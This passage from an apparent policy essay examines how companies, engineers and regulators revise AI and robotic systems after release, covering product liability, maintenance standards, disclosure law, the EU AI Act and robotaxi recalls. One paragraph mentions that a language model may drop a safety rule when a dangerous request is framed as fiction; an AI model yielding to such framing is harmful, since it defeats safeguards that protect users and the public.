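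Suppose a company sells a robot that helps frail people at home. It can light the way, offer an arm, call a relative, or hold someone about to fall. One night an 84-year-old woman gets up to use the bathroom and tells the robot not to touch her. Its sensors show that she is unsteady. The robot ought to respect her refusal and prevent a fall, but it may not be able to do both. Because the designers ranked refusals first, it returns to its charging station. She then falls and breaks a hip.

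A broken hip is damage, but the conflict is not in itself a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a robot to do the impossible. The robot is defective if its handling of the conflict did not give her the safety she was entitled to expect. Several factors in the directive favour her. Courts must consider foreseeable use, and people often refuse help. They must also consider the needs of the intended users and, for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. In the company's favour, a competent adult may refuse to be held, and we would not blame a human carer for respecting that refusal.

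Izquierdo Grau cites legal scholars who propose two tests for defects in learning products. One compares the product's risk with the risk if a human did the same job. Under the other, a product is defective if the manufacturer could have avoided the harm with a reasonable alternative. A good carer would probably have let the woman walk, but with the light on and a hand ready behind her. The robot could have done the same, so its retreat to the charging station looks like a defect under either test. If it had done this and she had still fallen, it probably would not be defective, and only the moral conflict would remain. A product is therefore defective under these tests mainly where the company could have enlarged what the Delft philosophers call the opportunity set.

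The directive exempts defects that result from complying with the law, and national law forbids restraining a competent adult. The company might use this exemption to justify the robot not holding her, but not its leaving the room, which no such law requires.

Suppose that, a year after launch, the company has recorded 30 falls after refusals. In Iowa it would very likely have to warn its customers, because it knows of the risk and can reach every user, and many of them probably don't realise that the robot withdraws. They can act on a warning by fitting a handrail or asking a relative to stay. Section 11 would not require the company to recall the robots, and in Illinois it would not even have to warn users. In both states, an injured user could still sue over the original design. In the EU, the company would be liable for later injuries if it had not supplied an update needed to keep the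 robot safe. If it had supplied one and the woman carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce her compensation.

The company might instead reverse the ranking, so that the robot holds anyone who is about to fall, whatever they say. If it bruises the woman, or if she develops a diagnosable anxiety disorder, the directive recognises the damage. But if she is only humiliated, and from then on stays in bed at night to avoid being grabbed, she has no claim under the directive, because it allows compensation for non-material loss only where that loss follows from recognised damage. An American claim under section 10 also requires harm to persons or property, and humiliation alone will rarely qualify. The directive leaves intact any claim she might have on other legal grounds, such as unlawful touching.

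Under product liability, then, a broken hip can cost the company a great deal of money, while an ignored refusal usually costs it nothing. A company that follows its lawyers' estimates will tend to make the robot hold people too readily. Falls will decline, so the company's records will seem to justify the choice. To weigh the two requirements fairly, it would have to record ignored refusals as carefully as falls and ask users how they felt about being ignored.

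### The dispute over AI liability in October 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims, which could have helped people with harms such as discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members wanted such rules back. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, answered that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

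Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation, because a rulebook for companies does not by itself pay anybody who is hurt. The other side's favourite comparison, made by the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, is between AI and a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. But an exploding charger does damage that the law already recognises, and no moral requirement favours the explosion. Making AI companies liable in the same way as charger makers would cover the broken hip of the woman with the robot, but it would cover the ignored refusal only if legislators also widened the list of damage that counts.

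## Software engineering: maintenance, professional codes and security patches

A company that expects to pay for injuries involving its robot will ask its engineers to change the robot. Engineers were revising released software long before courts took much interest in it. They have a standard vocabulary for such changes, codes of ethics that deal with errors, and, in computer security, a well-tested routine for finding and fixing flaws. Nobody designed these for moral conflicts, but an engineer who discovers such a conflict will probably turn to them first.

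### Kinds of maintenance

Engineers call work on software after delivery maintenance. The main international standard on it is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2022), usually known by its number, 14764. Its final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021), divides changes into corrections, which make software meet requirements that somebody has already defined, and enhancements, which implement new ones. The home-care robot can illustrate the kinds within each group:

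| Kind | Group | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correction | Repair a problem that has come to light | The robot should stop when its user says "stop", but sometimes fails to hear her |
| Preventive | Correction | Repair a hidden fault before it causes trouble in use | An engineer notices that the fall detector will fail after 500 days without a restart |
| Adaptive | Enhancement | Keep the software usable when its surroundings change | The relatives' phones get a new operating system |
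| Perfective | Enhancement | Improve the software or the information it gives users | The robot explains more clearly why it is following someone |
| Additive | Enhancement | Add functions | The robot can now switch on lights in other rooms |

Emergency maintenance is an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until engineers can repair it properly, and it may limit what the system does. For example, the firm behind the triage tool might switch off its rankings for patients with vague complaints while it works on a better version.

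An early edition of SWEBOK, a guide to the knowledge that software engineers share, said that over 80% of maintenance effort goes to work other than repair. It added that users often file problem reports that are really requests for enhancements, so disagreements over whether a change is a repair or an enhancement are not new.

### Whether a moral revision is a correction

The standard defines a correction by reference to existing requirements, so whether a change counts as a correction depends on what someone had already specified. Cruise's software recorded a side impact when the car had run someone over. Making it record the right kind of impact is a correction, because the software wasn't doing what its designers intended. But the home-care robot returned to its charging station as designed. Changing that behaviour means changing a requirement, so it is an enhancement, even if the old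 requirement was bad.

A revision is harder to classify when nobody wrote a ranking. Suppose the designers of the triage tool never considered patients who get worse in the waiting room. A rule about them is new, so on a strict reading it is an enhancement. But the hospital's contract probably also requires the tool to support safe care, and a tool that doesn't detect when waiting patients collapse fails that requirement, so the same rule is also a correction. The supplier will cite the detailed specification and the hospital will cite the general clause, and both will be reading the contract accurately. Their disagreement results from the semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify.

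The general clause should take precedence where everyone agrees that the system did the wrong thing. Engineers already accept that meeting a specification is not enough. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 2018) gives the example of a reading app that enlarges text for people with poor sight but prints the instructions for enlarging it in tiny letters. It calls the app an ethical failure, although the app meets its technical requirement.

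However, "correction" is a misleading word where reasonable people disagree, because it implies that there was a right answer and the software missed it. That is true of a car driving off with a person underneath it, but not of how many extra minutes a new patient should wait so that a nurse can recheck those already there.

### Who pays and who approves

Under many maintenance contracts, the supplier repairs faults at its own expense and the customer pays for new functions. The published standard points the same way for large additions, describing additive maintenance as work "with identified opportunities to negotiate" resources and service levels. (The final draft had "without" in place of "with", so anyone who relied on the draft would have had it backwards.)

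Whether a change is labelled a correction or a new requirement also affects who has to agree to it. The maintenance team can check a correction against the existing specification, but a new requirement needs a new specification, which someone has to approve. The 1999 IEEE-CS/ACM *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* calls for engineers to obtain the appropriate approvals for specifications. It also calls for them to make sure that the employer and the client understand and accept significant trade-offs, and that users and the public can consider them.

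Suppose the triage firm would need four months to rebalance urgency against waiting time. If the parties call this a correction, the firm pays and starts at once, but its engineers may choose the new balance without the clinical approval that patients need. If they call it a new requirement, the hospital's clinicians get to approve the balance, but patients must wait for the fix until the hospital finds the money.

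A better contract would separate who pays from who approves. The firm would pay to resolve a dangerous conflict, as it would for a correction, and the hospital would approve the revision, as it would for a new requirement. The firm might fairly object that it would then have to pay every time the hospital changed its mind about ethics. To address this, the contract could make the hospital pay when the conflict comes from a use it introduced or a preference it changed. The standard leaves these terms to the parties and offers only guidance, to which nobody can claim conformance.

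### What the professional codes require

Several clauses of the joint code bear on conflicts that appear after release:

- Engineers must find, correct and report errors, both in the software they work on and in its "associated documents" (clause 6.08).
- They disclose any actual or potential danger to appropriate people or authorities (1.04).
- They treat maintenance with the same professionalism as new development (3.15).
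- Managers do not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project (5.12).

A specification counts as one of the "associated documents", so an engineer who finds an indefensible ranking in the robot's specification has to report it, even if the code runs perfectly. Calling a disputed ranking an "error" would presuppose a correct answer. Clause 3.03 fits such cases better because it covers identifying, defining and addressing ethical issues.

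ACM's own code is newer and more explicit about systems that change. It requires people responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible (1.2). If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, computing professionals must keep reassessing them as the system changes, or else not release it (2.5). On this view, a company that can't afford to keep reassessing such a robot should not sell it.

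Under clause 3.6, leaders should take care when they change or discontinue features that people still depend on, and should tell users about the risks of unsupported software long before support ends. A woman who is used to a robot that leaves when told may be frightened by one that stays, so the company should tell her about the correction before making it.

The radiation machine Therac-25 shows why a duty to follow up reports matters. It gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists inadequate investigation of accident reports among the causes, along with software errors and poor testing. The machine had a defect rather than a moral conflict, and analysts found it hard to blame any one person. But whoever was at fault, a proper investigation of the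 first overdose might have spared the later patients.

### What force the codes have

The joint code applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, but it contains no enforcement procedure. ACM enforces its own code, but only against its members. A complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file a complaint. The penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through suspension, to expulsion. If a case reaches a hearing before ACM's full Council, a penalty requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, as an employer might have in a dispute over its own product.

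ACM keeps most of its findings confidential, so engineers can learn little from past cases about what the duty to correct errors requires in practice. According to Communications of the ACM, some people argue that the society's central position in computing obliges it to disclose more.

Even expulsion has limited effect, because in most places people can write software for a living without belonging to a professional body. An expelled ACM member can keep working, unlike a doctor who is struck off. The codes probably do more good inside companies, where an engineer who wants to delay a release can cite them to a manager, and in court, where a lawyer might use them to show what a careful engineer would have done.

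### Licences that disclaim all warranty

The MIT License, one of the most common open-source licences, provides software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for any damages. Many commercial licences contain similar terms. An engineer can therefore have a professional duty to correct an error even when the employer has not promised the customer a correction.

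A licence that disclaims liability is compatible with the professional codes, because the licence governs what the customer can claim under the contract and the codes concern what the engineer ought to do. A volunteer who gives a program away has a good reason to disclaim liability, since few people would publish free software if each bug could bankrupt them. A company that sells a robot and keeps control of its software has a much weaker reason. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum objected in the 1990s that software companies claimed extensive ownership rights over their programs while denying responsibility for them.

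A disclaimer also can't waive the claims of people who never accepted it, such as pedestrians, and even an injured buyer can usually still sue under product liability law. If a program only annoys or humiliates someone, the disclaimer may well settle the legal question, but the moral duty to revise the program remains.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security is the field in which a duty to correct software is most developed. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and whoever finds one faces a moral conflict. Users ought to know that they are in danger, but publishing the flaw also tells attackers how to use it. Security researchers have developed a procedure, called coordinated disclosure, that meets both requirements after a delay:

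1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the developer, or to a national response team if nobody at the company answers.
2. The developer confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. They agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away.
4. The developer writes a patch, tests it and sends it to users.
5. The finder and the developer publish the details, so that users understand why they need the patch and other developers can look for the same flaw.

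If the developer does not fix a reported flaw before the disclosure deadline, the person who found it may publish it. This threat gives companies a reason to act even where no law requires them to.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has turned much of this custom into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples. The Act excludes motor vehicles and medical devices, which have their own rules. It would therefore cover the home-care robot, unless the robot counts as a medical device, but it would not cover a robotaxi.

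The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. They concern severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those that a malicious actor is reliably known to have used without the system owner's permission. Suppose the robot's manufacturer learns that someone has broken into several robots and moved their arms. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page and the Act itself set out what follows:

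1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning, naming the member states where it knows the robot is on sale.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done so far, and what users can do.
3. It informs the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it is too slow, the authorities may tell them instead.
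4. Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, it sends a final report covering the severity of the flaw, its impact, any information about the attacker, and the remedy. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer reports once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the robot is on sale. In exceptional cases the team may delay passing it on, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. Organisations supporting open-source software must report too, to the extent that they take part in developing a product (ENISA, 2026,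 *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*). Reporting does not in itself increase liability, which removes one motive for the kind of silence that Cruise was fined for.

None of these deadlines applies to the repair itself. The 14-day period starts only once a remedy exists, and the Act's duty to repair applies from 11 December 2027, mainly to products that reach the market from then on. Until that date, the Act requires the robot's manufacturer to report an attack but not to fix the flaw that allowed it.

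From then on, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period lasts at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Manufacturers must state the end date at the time of purchase, and must keep each security update available for ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. Updates are normally free, so there is no dispute over whether a patch is a correction or an enhancement.

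A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a third-party component, even a free one, must report it to the component's maintainer, remedy it in its own product, and share any fix it has developed. The volunteer who published the component "as is" gives no warranty, but the manufacturer must still act to protect the user. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it without waiting for an order, which is much more than American courts usually require.

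### What would carry over to moral conflicts

When engineers patch a security vulnerability in a robot, they know what counts as a repair and can test for it, because everyone except the attacker wants strangers kept out. With a moral conflict, people may not agree on what counts as a repair. If an update makes the robot stay beside a user who has told it to leave, her daughter may see the change as a repair, while the user sees it as a new fault.

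The contrast between security flaws and moral conflicts is not absolute. Security measures can burden users, and ACM's code warns against precautions that are too confusing or that inhibit legitimate use. Some moral conflicts also involve an outcome that people agree is wrong, such as a car driving off with someone underneath. Developers could correct those with almost the same routine they use for security patches.

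Parts of the routine still make sense for disputed conflicts. The Act requires a contact point that users can reach by means other than automated tools, and a family worried about the robot's behaviour needs one just as much. A firm can report within twenty-four hours that a problem exists, even though it needs longer to decide what a robot should do about refusals. If it finds a conflict in a rented language model, it could report it to the model's developer and share its own workaround. With a stated support period, buyers would know how long someone will keep revising the robot's priorities.

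The researchers who reported five inconsistencies to OpenAI completed roughly the first two steps of coordinated disclosure. But OpenAI had no agreed deadline for finishing its internal discussions, and one would be easy to add.

Other parts of the Act would work poorly for moral conflicts. The Act requires urgent reports only when there is a malicious actor or a threat to the product's security, so it would not require one when an 84-year-old refuses help and falls, even after thirty such falls. A rule for moral conflicts would need another trigger, such as an injury or a certain number of similar complaints, and people would disagree about where to set it.

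Secrecy is also harder to justify for moral conflicts than for security vulnerabilities. Researchers keep a vulnerability quiet so that attackers don't learn of it before the patch is ready, but people can't debate a disputed ranking of values if they don't know about it. Some moral conflicts can also be exploited. For example, a user may discover that a language model drops a safety rule when a dangerous request is presented as fiction. A short private period would be reasonable in such cases, as long as the developer publishes the new ranking afterwards.

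A developer also shouldn't install a disputed revision as quietly as a security patch. Few users would object to an update that locks out strangers, but more might object to one that changes when a robot may touch them. The Act also lets a software manufacturer patch only its latest version if users can move to it at no cost. That works for security because users don't want to keep a vulnerability, but some may have good reasons to prefer the old ranking. The developer could keep that ranking as a setting where the law and other people's safety allow it.

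### The engineer's duty and the manufacturer's liability

Engineers' duties under the professional codes differ from product liability in almost every respect:

| | Engineer's duty under the codes | Manufacturer's product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An error, a danger or a sign of risk, even if nobody has come to harm | Harm that the law recognises, caused by a defect or, in many American states, by an unreasonable failure to warn |
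| Bearer | Each engineer who works on the software, and the managers | The company that makes the product, and sometimes those who import or sell it |
| Content | Detect, correct and report errors, mitigate harm, reassess risks | Pay compensation; in many American states, also warn existing owners |
| Duration | While the engineer works on the software, with no fixed number of years | In the EU, normally ten years from the product's release; in the United States, it varies by state |
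| Sanction | For ACM members, anything from a letter to expulsion; for others, usually nothing | Damages, which can run to millions |

For moral conflicts, the most important difference between product liability and an engineer's professional duty is what triggers them. A company becomes liable only when someone suffers a kind of damage the law recognises, whereas an engineer has a duty as soon as a problem comes to light. If a robot grabs a woman who has refused help and she is humiliated but unhurt, she probably has no product liability claim. An engineer who reads her complaint must still report it, and must help correct the robot if its behaviour was wrong.

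The sanctions also differ greatly. A company that loses in court may pay millions, while an engineer who keeps quiet risks, at worst, expulsion from a voluntary professional society. Speaking up may be riskier, because an employer that hasn't adopted the code can ignore its clause against punishing people who raise concerns. The engineer may also lack the authority to release an update. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the problems of weak sanctions and limited authority by placing the duty on the company and backing it with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the duty covers only security.

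## Regulators' orders to correct, and checking that a fix works

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to repair their products, but only for security flaws. The EU's AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and American vehicle law covers defects that make a car unreasonably dangerous. Under both, a regulator can order a correction before anybody sues. The AI Act's system is new, and much of it has yet to take effect. The American system dates from 1966, and Waymo's robotaxis have recently tested it on the problem of how to tell whether a correction has worked.

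### The corrective chain in the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The Act's own list includes tools for triaging emergency patients, so the hospital's triage tool is a suitable example of how the duties fit together.

The chain starts with the provider, in that example the small firm that built the tool. Under *Article 72*, the official text of which Mishcon de Reya reprints, the firm must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the tool performs throughout its life. As under the German product-monitoring duty, waiting for complaints is not enough. The firm may find this hard because it rents its language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring software, and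 their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes how a company that builds on another's model can lack the technical information it needs to show compliance.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as the deployer, to monitor the tool and inform the firm of relevant problems. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the firm and the regulator and suspend use. "Risk" here means more danger than is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so the hospital must make a moral judgment to know whether the duty applies. Suspension is also a blunt response, and a sensible regulator would accept a narrower one, such as having staff ignore the rankings only for people with vague complaints.

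The European Commission's *Article 20* then requires the firm to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool if the firm has reason to think it breaches the Act. If the tool presents a risk, the firm must also inform the regulator and investigate the causes with the hospital that reported it.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights law. The provider must report within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider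 within 24 hours takes over the provider's duties. If the triage tool is legally a medical device, under the AI Act its provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers the two patients' collapses.

Article 73 also forbids the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. An update can erase the behaviour that investigators need to see. A developer who needs to protect people quickly should therefore tell the regulator, keep an exact copy of the old version, and then install the fix.

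If the firm does too little, the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can step in. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. The authority evaluates a system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk.
2. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
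3. The company must apply the correction to every such system it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority itself restricts, withdraws or recalls the system and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
5. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

### Orders against systems that break no rule

A moral conflict can cause harm without any breach of the Act. Even if the triage firm has documented everything, tested the tool thoroughly and told hospitals about its limits, frail patients may still wait too long. Article 20 doesn't require a correction if the tool conforms to the Act.

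The European Commission's *Article 82* applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. This is one of the few legal provisions that fit a moral conflict well, because nobody has to prove a defect or wait for an injury. It also gives the decision to a public body, as Wright's argument requires when people reasonably disagree about rights.

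Its weakness is the demand that the system "no longer presents that risk". In a real conflict, reducing one risk may increase another. If the tool moves frail patients up the list, someone with chest pain may wait longer. An authority that looks only at the complaint could order a correction that does more harm than the original ranking, so it should ask for figures on both groups.

### Which duties apply now

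In July 2026, shortly before most of the Act was due to apply, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections include Articles 20 and 26. The other articles in the chain come later in the Act and kept their original date.

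| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Provider monitors the system in use | 2 August 2026 |
| 26(5) | Deployer monitors, gives notice and suspends use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 20 | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | Same as Article 26(5) |
| 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
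| 79 and 82 | Authority orders a correction | 2 August 2026 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. But the duties in Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. A provider can therefore argue that it has nothing to monitor or report yet. Another provision supports this argument. For a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds the companies involved only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. So for now, Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical force for most high-risk systems.

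Article 79 has more effect because it covers any AI system that presents a risk. Authorities can already base an order on the Act's prohibitions or its transparency rules, but few moral conflicts involve a breach of either. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists both among the parts of the Act that authorities can now enforce.

The exemption for older systems also gives developers a reason not to correct them. Suppose a private clinic uses a triage tool that went on sale in 2026. If the developer leaves the tool alone, it can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. If the developer redesigns it in 2028 to recheck waiting patients, the tool may have to meet all of those rules. Legislators could remove this incentive by exempting changes whose only purpose is to reduce a known risk.

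Some of these systems are largely outside the chain. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, so it would not govern a robotaxi's behaviour after a crash. The Omnibus moved machinery, which probably includes the home-care robot, into the same category. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements reflecting Articles 72 and 73, among others, to machinery law.

A language model company that sells its own chatbot or agent will usually deal with the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can accept a company's commitments, make them binding, and charge a daily penalty if the company breaks them. It can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information. Reopening is useful because a fix may look adequate when the case closes and fail a few months later.

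### What records of past incidents show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies already do what such laws require. In May 2026 they published an analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. From its 1,365 records they selected incidents from 2020 to 2026 that bore on governance after release, and removed scams, malicious misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. That left 480. Software then searched the reports and other data on each incident for signs of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main findings were:

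- In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires.
- Among the incidents to which Article 73 would apply, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report.
- In 57.5%, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly in reaction to harm or outside pressure.
- Internal monitoring detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the rest to light.
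- The software classed 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks.

There was too little public evidence to reach a verdict on 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied.

None of this shows that a company broke Article 72 or 73, because neither applied until three months after the study appeared. News stories about a chatbot's bad advice also rarely mention whether the company had a monitoring plan, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it had none.

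Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to a comparison between incidents detected by internal monitoring and those found by outsiders. Under Article 72, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed full or partial compliance, against 5.3% of the others. They warn that the internally detected group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. The comparison is also circular, because the software used how an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so incidents that monitoring detected were bound to score well.

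The figure of 57.5% for withdrawals may be too high. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to code 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but a search for words such as "recall" and "shutdown" can also pick up stories in which critics only demanded a recall or shutdown.

The finding that outsiders discover most known failures is more believable, although it is also biased, because problems that companies catch and fix quietly rarely reach a public database. It suggests that a regulator should not rely on the developer alone to check whether a correction has worked.

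### Vehicle recalls in the United States

In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 applies the same rules to a robotaxi's software as to a brake pipe. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, then notify owners and provide a free repair, replacement or refund. The right to a free remedy ends 15 years after the first sale. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but most recalls are formally voluntary, even when the manufacturer acts under pressure from the agency.

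The statute defines a defect circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A federal appeals court gave a fuller definition in a 1975 case about General Motors' truck wheels. It held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures that result from foreseeable misuse by owners. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A defect can qualify even if nobody has been hurt and the manufacturer was not careless.

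Because the definition includes performance, a manufacturer can't avoid the statute's requirements by showing that its software ran as designed. Cruise could therefore recall the software behind its post-collision pullover without first settling whether the maneuver was a bad design or a malfunction. The statute can also force a recall as well as a warning, whereas American product liability law mostly doesn't require recalls.

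NHTSA can also investigate whether a recall worked, through a recall query. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a query because cars with the new software had crashed and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. If the agency finds after a hearing that a remedy is inadequate, it can order the manufacturer to do more. But the statute doesn't specify how many trouble-free miles or encounters would show that a remedy is adequate.

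### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's recall of early 2022 is a clear example of a deliberate trade-off that the law treated as a defect. The company was testing driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving Beta, and some settings let the car roll at up to 5.6 mph through junctions with stop signs on every approach. According to Tesla's recall report, the car did so only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, had enough visibility, and was at a junction where every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

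The software worked as designed. Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and a car that always stops completely may irritate the people behind it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there was no safety issue because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla nevertheless recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a remote update.

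The moral conflict here was weak. The law requires a full stop, and the reasons against stopping were a few seconds of travel time and some annoyance. Even if Musk was right about the risk at empty junctions, legislatures had already decided how drivers must weigh caution against convenience, and Tesla had no authority to choose differently for other road users.

This correction was also easy to check. Tesla had written a rule that permitted rolling stops, so an inspector could confirm that the rule was gone and test the car at a few dozen junctions. Failures that happen when a car misreads a scene are much harder to rule out.

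### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, with some exceptions for divided roads. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus as children got off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway and that neither the lights nor the stop arm was visible from the car. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

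In a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district told Waymo that cameras on its buses had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. Five happened that month, after Waymo had said that software changes would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law, but the company declined.

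In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that it had finished installing by 17 November, before it filed the recall. But the district kept reporting violations, and by late January 2026 its count was above twenty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, then opened its own inquiry. In a 12 January incident that it examined, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

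That case is relevant to the remote check Koopman recommends after a collision. The check helps only if the person looks carefully and the picture is good enough, so a developer that adds a human check has to test the human part as well as the software.

NHTSA opened another investigation in January, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child, who had run out from behind a parked car, had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The agency wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a street next to a school at drop-off time.

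### The freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that the company had issued two more recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

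Over the same period, Waymo built up a very good crash record. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, reported by Fortune, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The crash record and the school bus violations matter for different decisions. The crash figures are a strong reason to keep the cars on the road, since many of their passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers. But they are little evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, because most illegal passes hurt nobody and don't appear in injury statistics until a car hits a child. A developer with an excellent average still has to correct a known fault, just as a person who has driven for thirty years without an accident still has to stop for a school bus.

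### Conflicts and plain failures

Most of these events were plain failures, not conflicts between two serious duties. When a bus is letting children off, the law and the children's safety both require a car to stop, and the only consideration against stopping is a short delay. A car that drives into a closed construction zone or tries to get around a police roadblock has misread the scene or followed a bad rule.

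The Santa Monica collision is closer to a moral conflict. A car could almost eliminate the risk of hitting a child who runs out by passing every school at walking pace, but it would hold up everyone behind it, including parents and ambulances. Some speed between walking pace and 17 mph balances safety against delay, and reasonable people may disagree about what it is.

An ordinary failure can also lead to a moral conflict. A driverless car that enters a freeway closure must either stop and risk blocking workers or being hit from behind, or drive on past people on foot. Cruise's car faced a similar choice after its first stop. The best correction is to keep the car out of the closure, but the developer must still decide what the car should do if it gets in.

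To check a fix for a plain failure, a regulator can count how often the car does the wrong thing. For a moral conflict, it needs to count at least two kinds of bad outcome, because a revision can reduce one by increasing the other. If Waymo made its cars stop for any large yellow vehicle, illegal passes of school buses would fall, but the cars might then block roads behind empty parked buses.

### How much evidence a fix needs

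Suppose Waymo installs new software, and its cars then meet 20 stopped school buses without an error. That is only weak evidence that the fix works. If the cars still failed once in every 20 encounters on average, they would have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 without a failure.

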